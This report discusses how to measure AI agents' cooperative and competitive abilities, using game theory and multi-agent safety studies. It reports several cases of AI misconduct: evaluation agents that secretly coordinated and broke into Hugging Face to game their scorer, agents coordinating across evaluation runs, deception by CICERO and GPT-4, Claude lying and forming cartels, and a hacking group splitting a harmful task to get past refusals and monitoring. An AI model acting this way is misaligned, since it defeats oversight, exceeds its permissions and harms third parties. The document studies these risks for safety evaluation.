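# Measuring cooperation and competition as separate abilities of AI agents

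## What cooperative and competitive ability mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting in an environment, for example by repairing software, bidding in an auction or booking a trip. Increasingly, the environment contains other agents, whose actions partly determine how well the agent does. A player is anyone, human or machine, whose choices affect the outcome, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. Cooperative ability is how well an agent can raise a group's joint payoff when it tries to. Competitive ability is how well an agent can raise its own payoff, when it tries to, against players who want to lower it.

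In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) divided social intelligence into the ability to perform well when other agents share the same rewards and the ability to perform well when they compete for them. They deliberately left out traits such as generosity and openness, so a very sociable agent that scores badly has little social intelligence by their definition.

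### Three kinds of task

Whether a task can bring out cooperative or competitive ability depends on how the players' interests relate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for AI that helps people and machines cooperate, sorts situations by whether the players' payoffs rise and fall together.

In a common-interest task, all players rank the outcomes the same way, so they only need to coordinate. An example is two people carrying a sofa down a narrow staircase. Two runners who both want the gold medal have opposed interests, because each wants to win it themselves. Coding agents that share one programming job have a common interest, and *CooperBench* (2026) found that the agents it tested did much worse together than a single agent with the same total workload.

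Agents can fail to coordinate even when each one follows a sound rule. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on a convention of pulling over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

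In a zero-sum task, one side gains exactly what the other loses. Examples include arm-wrestling, as well as chess, Go and two-player poker, where AI research had some of its best-known successes. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing which opponents it will face. Common-interest and mixed-motive tasks offer no such guarantee, because a good move depends on which of several workable conventions the partner follows.

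Most interactions in life are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The buyer and seller of a used car both prefer a sale to no sale, but disagree about the price. An AI example is GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. Each agent gains by taking more, but all lose if the stock collapses. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of the 15 models in the original 2024 study kept the resource from collapsing in 54% of cases.

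To see how common each kind of game is, Dafoe and colleagues looked at games in which two players each have two choices. If one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. That count weights every game equally, and there is no reason to expect the games to be equally common in the world, but they believe pure conflict is rare there too.

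### Why one choice reveals so little

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a binding agreement, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives Row a higher payoff either way, and the same holds for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get a joint payoff of 2, when they could have had 6 by both cooperating.

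A single act of cooperation in a game doesn't show that an agent can raise a group's payoff when doing so is difficult. The agent may have misread the payoff table, or it may be a one-line program that always cooperates. It may also be playing a near-copy of itself and reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, an argument that some decision theorists take seriously.

Defection doesn't show competitive ability either. A program that always defects plays the one-shot game as well as any selfish player can, but it would lose to a beginner at chess. Defection also doesn't prove hostility, since a player who would like mutual cooperation may defect for fear of getting 0.

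Repeating the game begins to reveal differences between the candidates. The program that always cooperates and tit-for-tat both cooperate on the first move, but tit-for-tat then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, the unconditional cooperator scores 0 and its opponent scores 50, while tit-for-tat scores 9 and its opponent scores 14. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each scores 30.

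An agent shows even more ability if it can change the situation. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one player solves the dilemma by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates out of self-interest. An agent that finds and sets up such an arrangement raises the joint payoff from 2 to 6.

Some test designers try to keep an agent's willingness to cooperate from affecting its results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains for others as well. Even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate in these scenarios, so failure is stronger evidence of a lack of skill, though not proof.

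### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish an agent's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do without being asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes deception as the capability to produce outputs that misrepresent what a system's internal representations suggest, when doing so brings an advantage. In one case it cites, CICERO, Meta's system for playing the negotiation board game Diplomacy, misled and betrayed human players. In another, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would help it with a CAPTCHA.

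A few cases of deception are enough to show that a system *can* deceive, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. A model that never lies in a thousand ordinary conversations might still lie very well when told to. To measure the capability, an evaluator tells the agent to deceive and counts how often the target believes it. To measure the propensity, the evaluator gives the agent a goal without mentioning deception and counts every attempt to deceive, however clumsy. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that models can underperform on purpose, so even the capability score depends on the agent's effort.

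The same distinction applies to cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, asks applicants to distinguish cooperative capabilities from cooperative propensities. An evaluator may therefore want to know four things about an agent: its capability to cooperate, its propensity to cooperate, its capability to compete, and its propensity to compete.

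| | Capability | Propensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | Can the agent secure a good outcome for the group when told to? | Does it look for joint gains when nobody asks? |
| **Competition** | Can it beat a capable opponent when told to win? | Does it seek advantage over others when nobody asks? |

A close precedent for this table is a pilot in *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026). The researchers gave language models ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a shelter, and distinguished capability from propensity for both cooperative and manipulative behaviour. When the prompt asked directly for a fair compromise, the Claude models scored at the ceiling. The researchers also compared two requests for one-sided help, one for open and honest advocacy and one for the sharpest framing with brief caveats. Across seven models, asking for the sharpest framing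 raised manipulation scores by 1.17 points on a five-point scale and lowered scores for preserving dissenting concerns by 1.67.

So a perfect capability score coincided with worse behaviour under mild pressure. The pilot is a weak basis for ranking models because it had only ten scenarios and its main judge was itself a Claude model. Its manipulation part also covers only some of competition, because models had to recognise unfair influence in the capability test but never had to beat an opponent.

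Propensity also differs from ability in that an agent can have too much of it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores cooperativeness from −3, where an agent refuses to share or work jointly even when the task requires it, to +3, where it collaborates regardless of the consequences. Both extremes lead to wrong answers, but a single "cooperation score" that rises with every cooperative act would rank an agent at +3 highest.

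Propensity also varies with circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ties it to deployment conditions and concludes that the less a deployer knows about those conditions, the more the evaluation must rely on capability. An agent may also have both the skill and the will and still fail for lack of opportunity. For example, two willing agents may look incompetent if they have no way to exchange messages. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the preconditions for it.

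### The skills behind cooperation

Cooperative ability is itself a bundle. Dafoe and colleagues sort its parts into four groups and illustrate most of them with small games.

Understanding means taking account of what others believe, want and are likely to do. Suppose one researcher cares only about a particular problem, and a second would happily work on anything as long as they work together. If the second does not know what the first prefers, she may pick the wrong problem, leaving both worse off.

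Communication helps when knowing the payoffs is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets the worst outcome. One hunter can solve this by saying "stag" if the partner understands, because the partner's best reply is to hunt stag, which gives the speaker good reason to do the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, announcing a plan to cooperate achieves nothing, because a player who expects cooperation still gains by defecting. Players in that game need commitment, the ability to make promises that hold, whether through a contract, a reputation worth keeping or a step that is hard to reverse.

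Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape what everyone expects and what agents gain or lose from each choice. They belong to a group more than to any one member, so a test of a single agent can show only whether it uses, follows or helps to build them.

A competitor needs much of this as well, which is what makes these skills dual-use. How much it needs depends on the contest.

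| Group | Two-player zero-sum task | Mixed-motive task |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Needed, to predict the opponent | Needed, also to find weak points |
| Communication | Of no use between honest players: what one wants heard, the other should ignore | Needed, to bargain, bluff and detect bluffs |
| Commitment | Adds nothing to an equilibrium strategy, which already holds up against an opponent who knows it | Needed, to make threats credible |
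| Institutions | Little role beyond the rules of the game | Useful, to bend rules towards a narrow interest |

Understanding is therefore the only group that every competitor draws on, and a strong result in chess or Go leaves the other three largely untested. Some skills may still favour cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues conjecture that this is true of contracts that take effect only when all parties consent, and of channels for cheap talk (non-binding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff), since a listener who gains nothing from such a channel can ignore it.

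### Coalition, betrayal and collusion

With three or more players, cooperation and competition can happen in the same move. A coalition is a subset of the players who act together for a shared gain. Suppose three players divide 12 coins by majority vote. One player can get more coins only if another gets fewer, but any two can form a coalition, take 6 coins each and leave the third with none. The two need cooperative ability to agree on this split, and they use that ability to compete against the third player.

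The player left out can now offer one of the pair 8 coins to switch. An agent betrays a partner when it breaks, for gain, a commitment the partner has relied on. So accepting the offer is a betrayal if the player had promised to stay and their partner had turned down other offers because of that promise, but not if the two had only been talking. Defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is likewise not a betrayal unless a promise came first, and neither is breaking a promise through forgetfulness. An evaluator therefore needs a record of what the agents said as well as what they did.

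Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms a third party or that the people in charge have not allowed. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are shops that cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Their customer gets a payoff of 0 when both shops charge high prices and 6 when both charge low ones. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the shops' joint payoff from 2 to 6, but lowers the total for all three from 8 to 6. Someone who recorded only the shops' payoffs would give them the maximum score for cooperation.

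This may already be happening in real markets. Many German petrol stations began to use price-setting algorithms in 2017, and investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, as Hammond and colleagues recount. The same problem can arise in a team with a common goal. *Colosseum* (2026) studies groups that are nominally fully cooperative but become mixed-motive once some members have hidden objectives.

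Researchers disagree about whether collusion has to be secret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as secret collaboration that gets around the rules or aims of a system's designer. Foxabbott and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), require only that agents act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. They don't require secrecy or intent, because the harm is the same either way. Their definition is also more practical for testing, since an evaluator can observe a loss more easily than an intention. But it is broad enough to cover a football team, which benefits jointly at the other side's expense but isn't colluding, because the other side agreed to the contest. An evaluator therefore has to decide before the test who counts as a third party and which kinds of cooperation the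 rules permit.

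## Why safety assessments need both measurements

Developers test AI agents to make decisions such as whether to release an agent, what access to give it, or how many copies to run on one job. If a company wants 20 copies of a coding agent to share a large project, a high cooperation score is a reason to go ahead. If it also wants one copy to check another's code for sabotage, a strong tendency to help fellow agents is a reason for caution, because the checker may cover for the writer. And if the company sends the agent to bargain with suppliers, the agent has to compete well against someone who wants a different price.

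A single score for "getting on with other agents" can't guide all of these decisions. An agent might score high because it is good at shared work, eager to go along with others, or good at beating them. Hammond and colleagues note that regulators also use model evaluations to decide which systems need closer scrutiny, so they have the same problem.

### Three ways a group can fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents whose objectives partly differ fail to cooperate although people want them to. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The table matches each failure to the abilities and propensities behind it.

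| Failure | What is missing | What is present |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Cooperative ability, such as predicting a partner or settling on a convention | The will to cooperate, since all want the same outcome |
| Conflict | The ability to reach and keep a deal, or the will to look for one | A pull towards individual gain, which competitive ability can make more damaging |
| Collusion | The tendency to stay within limits that people have set | Cooperative ability and the propensity to use it |

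Agents can miscoordinate even when they share a goal, so making them more willing to help does not fix the problem. In the ambulance experiment, both driving models aimed to clear the road, but they blocked it because they followed different conventions. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' objectives differ from what people want, and more capable agents may produce worse results.

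Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome of a mixed-motive task that could have been better for one player without being worse for another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is a conflict, because both players get 1 and could have had 3. But if Row defects while Column cooperates, the payoffs are 5 and 0, and any outcome that is better for Column is worse for Row. This outcome is therefore not a conflict, and it isn't miscoordination or collusion either. Column's owner would still want to know that the agent is easy to exploit. Finding this out requires measuring competitive ability, which includes defence as well as attack.

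Conflict can come from a lack of skill or a lack of will, and the two need different remedies. Two agents that both want a deal may fail to reach one because each insists on a different way of dividing the gains. Better bargaining skills would help them, but would do little to prevent conflict with an agent that prefers to fight. Outcomes alone often don't show which problem caused a conflict. In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe, language-model agents ran eight simulated countries. All five models in the study escalated in some form, even when peaceful options were available. The models may have leaned towards aggression, or they may have failed to predict the consequences of their moves.

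An agent can also cause conflict while serving its owner perfectly. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. If every assistant did this, hardly anyone could get a table, even though each assistant would be following its user's wishes. They therefore argue that aligning each agent with the values and preferences of whoever it works for is not enough to make a group of agents safe.

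Where collusion is a risk, a high cooperation score is a bad sign, because the agents that cooperate best are also the best equipped to collude. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe have one AI system oversee or attack another, and they work only if the two don't cooperate. Drexler (2022) argued that developers could readily prevent collusion by restricting agents' communication channels, training data, objectives and so on. Hammond et al. (2025) replied that very few studies had tested whether such schemes withstand collusion.

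### Abilities with two uses

An evaluator cannot avoid the problem by measuring only the "good" social skills, because the same skills serve good and bad ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an introductory course, makes this argument skill by skill, beginning with commitment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can secure 3 for each player by binding itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Suppose the players can also pay each other. Row then binds itself to cooperate only if Column cooperates and hands over 1.5 of its 3. Column gets 1.5 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so it accepts, and Row ends up with 4.5. The joint payoff is 6 under either commitment, so a score based on it would be the same for both, even though the second leaves Column with a third of what Row gets.

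An agent that can bind itself can also make threats, for instance to damage a rival's systems unless the rival pays. Agents also gain an advantage by committing first, which creates what researchers call a commitment race. If Row and Column each rush to commit to demanding 4.5, their demands add up to 9, but there are only 6 to share. Neither can give way, so both end up with 1.

Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel, helps an agent work out what a partner needs, but also what a victim of manipulation will believe. Fishing quotas hold only if someone can sanction those who break them, but fishers who enforce a quota among themselves can also use that power to keep a newcomer off the lake. The Cooperative AI Foundation also includes opponent shaping, acting to influence how another agent learns, among such abilities. A price cartel could use all these abilities,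 because its members have to predict one another, promise to hold the price and punish anyone who undercuts it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that essentially all capabilities that let an agent influence others are dual-use, and that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion.

The same argument is also an objection to measuring these skills. Developers can train systems on a task with an automatic score, and they can use a published list of failures to decide what to improve. If the skills are dangerous in the wrong system, a good test may bring that danger sooner. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises the general concern, warning that a misaligned system with strong influence over others would be much more dangerous than one without it, and that researchers often can't undo a decision to publish.

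The usual reply is differential technology development, the idea that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do. Fast cars, for example, kill fewer people if seat belts are invented first. In this field, it would mean developing beneficial uses before harmful ones, such as contracts that bind only those who consent to them before techniques for steering other agents without their knowledge. But people rarely see the need for safety measures until accidents happen, and the Cooperative AI Foundation admits that nobody yet has a clear answer for cooperative AI. It advises researchers to weigh the risk each time they choose a project or decide what to publish, and to consult safety-minded colleagues.

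The objection applies most strongly to publicly releasing an environment that rewards manipulation or threats, and much less to a private test whose results inform a release decision. Ending the tests would not stop the skills from developing either. OpenAI already trains its frontier models to delegate tasks and exchange information because this lets them work faster.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

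OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents meant to work alone began to cooperate on a large scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave notes for each other on a shared internal service, which became a message board. They also reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

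METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat, so according to OpenAI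 their efforts didn't raise their scores.

The cooperation was nonetheless skilled. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success but gave the others useful information. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running lone agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. However, agents also duplicated work and sometimes got in each other's way.

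Most agents were also willing to join the attack. Of the 533 agents METR counted that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly took part. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but dropped its objection when another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

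ExploitGym was meant to measure the hacking ability of single agents, but scores from a run like this one don't do that, because some of the agents had help. A test that isolates each agent can't show whether it would join a group, take orders from one or make one more effective. The episode also weakens the case for relying on restricted communication to prevent collusion, although it did not test several other restrictions that Drexler proposed.

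The incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. The tasks put unusual pressure on the agents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during the evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. That figure covers only break-ins, so it doesn't show how much unauthorised cooperation would fall.

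OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from multi-agent training, in which agents do better by working together. In rare cases during training, agents without the official collaboration tool left notes on shared systems, often to help themselves remember things. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not the only agents there. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

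This explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also could not run the main model itself, and it gave much of its analysis to AI agents that made errors. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. It is also uncertain how much the coordination helped, since nobody ran a comparison group of agents without the board.

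Agents from another laboratory have since shown similar behaviour. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes findings announced in early August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. They also used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. But it suggests that the tendency is not limited to one company's models.

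### How much a swarm adds

To find out how much cooperation adds, an evaluator has to compare agents that can work together with agents that can't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares the two on finding security flaws in software. In the cooperative arrangement, 45 agents each had their own computer and access to a shared forum. They all received the same instruction, to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. In the other arrangement, agents worked independently, each on a part of the code the researchers assigned to it.

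With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Cooperation may not explain the whole of this more than tenfold difference, because the swarm also used 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3.

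The two groups searched different code, so even this threefold difference does not measure cooperation. The researchers pointed the independent agents at the core directories of each project, while the swarm could search anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside those directories. Without those flaws, the swarm found roughly 5 per million tokens and the independent agents found 3, and Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable in cost on the core code. Much of the swarm's apparent advantage came from being free to search where flaws were easier to find.

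The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, along with others that they missed. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually outperform independent search. A cleaner test would give 45 agents the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum. Anderson notes that cost per flaw may understate the danger in a real attack, where agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond.

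Finding flaws requires little cooperation, because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked swarms to build a text-based fantasy game, in which the parts have to fit together. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

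All the games were bad, so scoring only the finished games would have hidden these differences. The acceptance rate alone would also have misled an evaluator, because agents that had avoided one another would have scored as cooperative. The result partly supports the expectation that miscoordination fades as models improve. But Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents.

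### Safe members and unsafe groups

Anderson argues that a developer who certifies each agent separately often cannot infer that the group is safe. The group may lack a safety property that every member has, and it may also have dangerous capabilities that no single agent has.

The simplest way for this to happen is to divide a harmful job into harmless-looking parts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for cyber espionage. The group had one instance split the work into innocent-looking tasks, then passed these to other instances. Each instance received only a request that seemed acceptable, so the operation at first got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic later detected it and banned the accounts. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring one agent at a time fails against this kind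 of attack.

Harm can also arise without anyone intending it. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. An agent could get its own jobs through by asking for a place more often. Many agents did this, asking up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a habit that is harmless in one agent can bring down a system when a hundred agents share it.

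The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence than it first appears that groups make their members behave worse. Agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, which suggests that bad behaviour spread. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been inclined to misbehave before they found it, and used what they read there to justify what they were already doing. An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by placing randomly chosen agents on such a board and comparing them with agents working alone.

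### When the cure for one failure feeds another

Anderson warns against focusing on one failure, for example by training agents to distrust each other so that they don't collude, because each kind of training brings its own hazards. Training agents purely to cooperate reduces miscoordination, but it may also teach them to abandon their own task when a group asks. Rewarding each agent for its share of a joint result may encourage agents to claim credit falsely or hide their work from the others. Competitive training may make agents harder to exploit but also more likely to exploit others.

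Much of this is prediction, but some evidence supports the last point. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, Claude lied and formed cartels after training that included resistance to hostile agents. Anderson reports that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training and some business-specific training from Opus 4.8. Agents can also do harm by holding too firmly to their own goals. When Anthropic gave agents conflicting instructions for one shared codebase, they sabotaged each other.

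Two further tests show that agents can trust others too much or too little. In one, Anthropic had an agent make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent did better if it noticed the contradictions and stopped believing the liar. In the other, groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all members knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual members. The group did better if it listened to a lone dissenter. Making an agent generally more suspicious would help in the first test but hurt in the second.

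The trade-off isn't inevitable. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time in the second test, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Mythos 5 also kept its accuracy near 85% in the first test as the liar lied more often. It seems to have been better at judging whom to believe, rather than more or less trusting in general. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A developer would have to test how well agents work with legitimate partners before and after such training to learn whether it improves their judgement or only makes them more suspicious.

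### What system cards cover

Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. Anderson reported on 26 August 2026 that the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the document describing the model and its safety test results, contained some basic evaluations of multi-agent capability. He found only one other multi-agent evaluation in any system card, Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic is the only laboratory he names in discussing these evaluations, and his count does not cover cards published after that date. The evaluations are still a small step forward from February 2025, when Hammond and colleagues knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems.

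Agents from rival companies will interact once they are released, so their developers would ideally test them together, but that means giving competitors access to unreleased models or sensitive results. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests through their AI safety institutes. They add that researchers are still working out how interactions between agents would lead to serious harm, which makes it hard to decide what a joint test should include.

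## Choosing a task whose payoffs keep the two apart

An agent can show only the abilities that a task calls for, so an evaluator who wants to measure both cooperation and competition has to start by choosing the payoffs. The evaluator has three options: separate pure tasks, such as a shared building job for cooperation and chess for competition; one mixed-motive task with two scores; or a series of tasks that moves step by step from shared to opposed interests.

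Scores from pure tasks are the easiest to interpret, since even a selfish agent has reason to help when all players want the same outcome. But a building job and chess differ in much more than their payoffs. An agent that does well at one and badly at the other may know more about building than about chess. Pure tasks also leave out most bargaining, promises and threats.

A mixed-motive task brings these in, but one move can raise the cooperation score and lower the competition score, so the result depends on the agent's aims as well as its skill. A series of tasks in which interests gradually diverge shows where an agent's behaviour changes. However, it takes more runs, and the evaluator can explain the change only if the tasks differ in their payoffs and nothing else.

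### One test under different payoffs

An early experiment came close to that ideal. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) had simple programs move around a network of nine cells. A figure called Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and one called Evil left negative rewards. The researchers first tested each program alone, then put several in the network together under one of three rules: programs in the same cell split its reward, all programs pooled their rewards, or each of two teams pooled its own.

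Three of the six programs learned from experience. The others were an oracle that could foresee Good's next move, a follower that chased Good whenever it was in a neighbouring cell, and a program that moved at random. When each was tested alone, the learners slowly approached the follower's average reward of just over 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. With all six programs in the network, the learners did no better than the random mover, whether they competed or pooled their rewards.

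This collapse came mostly from the difficulty of learning the task and had little to do with cooperative or competitive ability. Each extra program multiplied the number of situations the learners had to tell apart, even if it only moved at random. Pooling rewards made learning harder still, because a program's reward then depended on everyone's moves and was a poor guide to the value of its own. With no other programs on the network, the three learners needed 100,000 steps to reach averages of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in competition, and they did slightly better when they pooled their rewards.

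An evaluator who skipped the solo runs might have concluded that the learners couldn't do the task at all. Skipping the runs that left out the random mover might have led the evaluator to blame the learners' social skills for a problem that any crowd would cause. A test of either ability therefore needs both kinds of control.

The competitive version also wasn't zero-sum. Programs that spread out can collect more in total than programs that crowd into one cell, so some moves help everyone. An evaluator can check whether a task is a pure contest by adding up the players' payoffs in each outcome, since the total never changes in a pure contest. In their later work on social tests, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also required that agents' actions and rewards depend on one another, which rules out tasks where agents work side by side without affecting each other.

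### Splitting a game into two parts

In a two-player game, simple arithmetic separates the common interest from the conflict. Let A be the first player's payoff in some outcome and B the second player's. Suppose each payoff consists of a common part C, which both players get, and a part D, which the first player gains and the second loses:

A = C + D

B = C − D

Adding the two equations gives A + B = 2C, and subtracting them gives A − B = 2D. Therefore:

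C = (A + B)/2

D = (A − B)/2

These equations have only one solution, so every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, built a theory of fair agreements on this split. Here it is for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Outcome | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Common part | Row's zero-sum part |
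|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the common part, Row does best by cooperating whatever Column does. Row gets 3 instead of 2.5 if Column cooperates, and 2.5 instead of 1 if Column defects. In the zero-sum part, Row gains 2.5 by defecting in either case. This is more than the 0.5 or 1.5 that Row loses in the common part by defecting, so a selfish player defects in the full game.

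The split also lets an evaluator build a series of games that differ only in their payoffs. The evaluator keeps the common part and multiplies the zero-sum part by a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0 the players have only a common interest, and at 1 they play the original game.

| Weight on the zero-sum part | Row's payoffs if Column cooperates | Row's payoffs if Column defects | Row's best choice |
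|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate 3, defect 2.5 | Cooperate 2.5, defect 1 | Cooperate |
| 0.4 | Cooperate 3, defect 3.5 | Cooperate 1.5, defect 1 | Do the opposite of Column |
| 1 | Cooperate 3, defect 5 | Cooperate 0, defect 1 | Defect |

The joint payoff of each outcome stays the same at every weight, so a joint payoff of 6 is always the best the pair can do. Row's best choice changes at weights of 0.2 and 0.6, so an agent whose behavior changes suddenly at those points may just be responding sensibly to the payoffs. To reach pure conflict, the evaluator drops the common part.

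The two parts can also be used to judge a negotiation. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), a short summary of the theory, gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

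Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there, and the first earns $300 and the second $100. Together they would earn the most, $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. The common part is half of that total, $340 each. In the zero-sum part, both vendors do best by choosing the beach, which is worth $100 to the first and −$100 to the second. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. To reach these amounts, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

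Kalai and Kalai call this result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. An evaluator could compare the vendors' total with $680 to see how well they cooperated, and the first vendor's income with $440 to see how well it bargained. If the first vendor earned $400, it would have earned more than its rival but less than the strength of its position justified.

### Limits of the split

The calculation adds one player's payoff to the other's, which makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit. Kalai and Kalai assume that payoffs are in money, that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a player, and that players can make binding agreements and pay each other.

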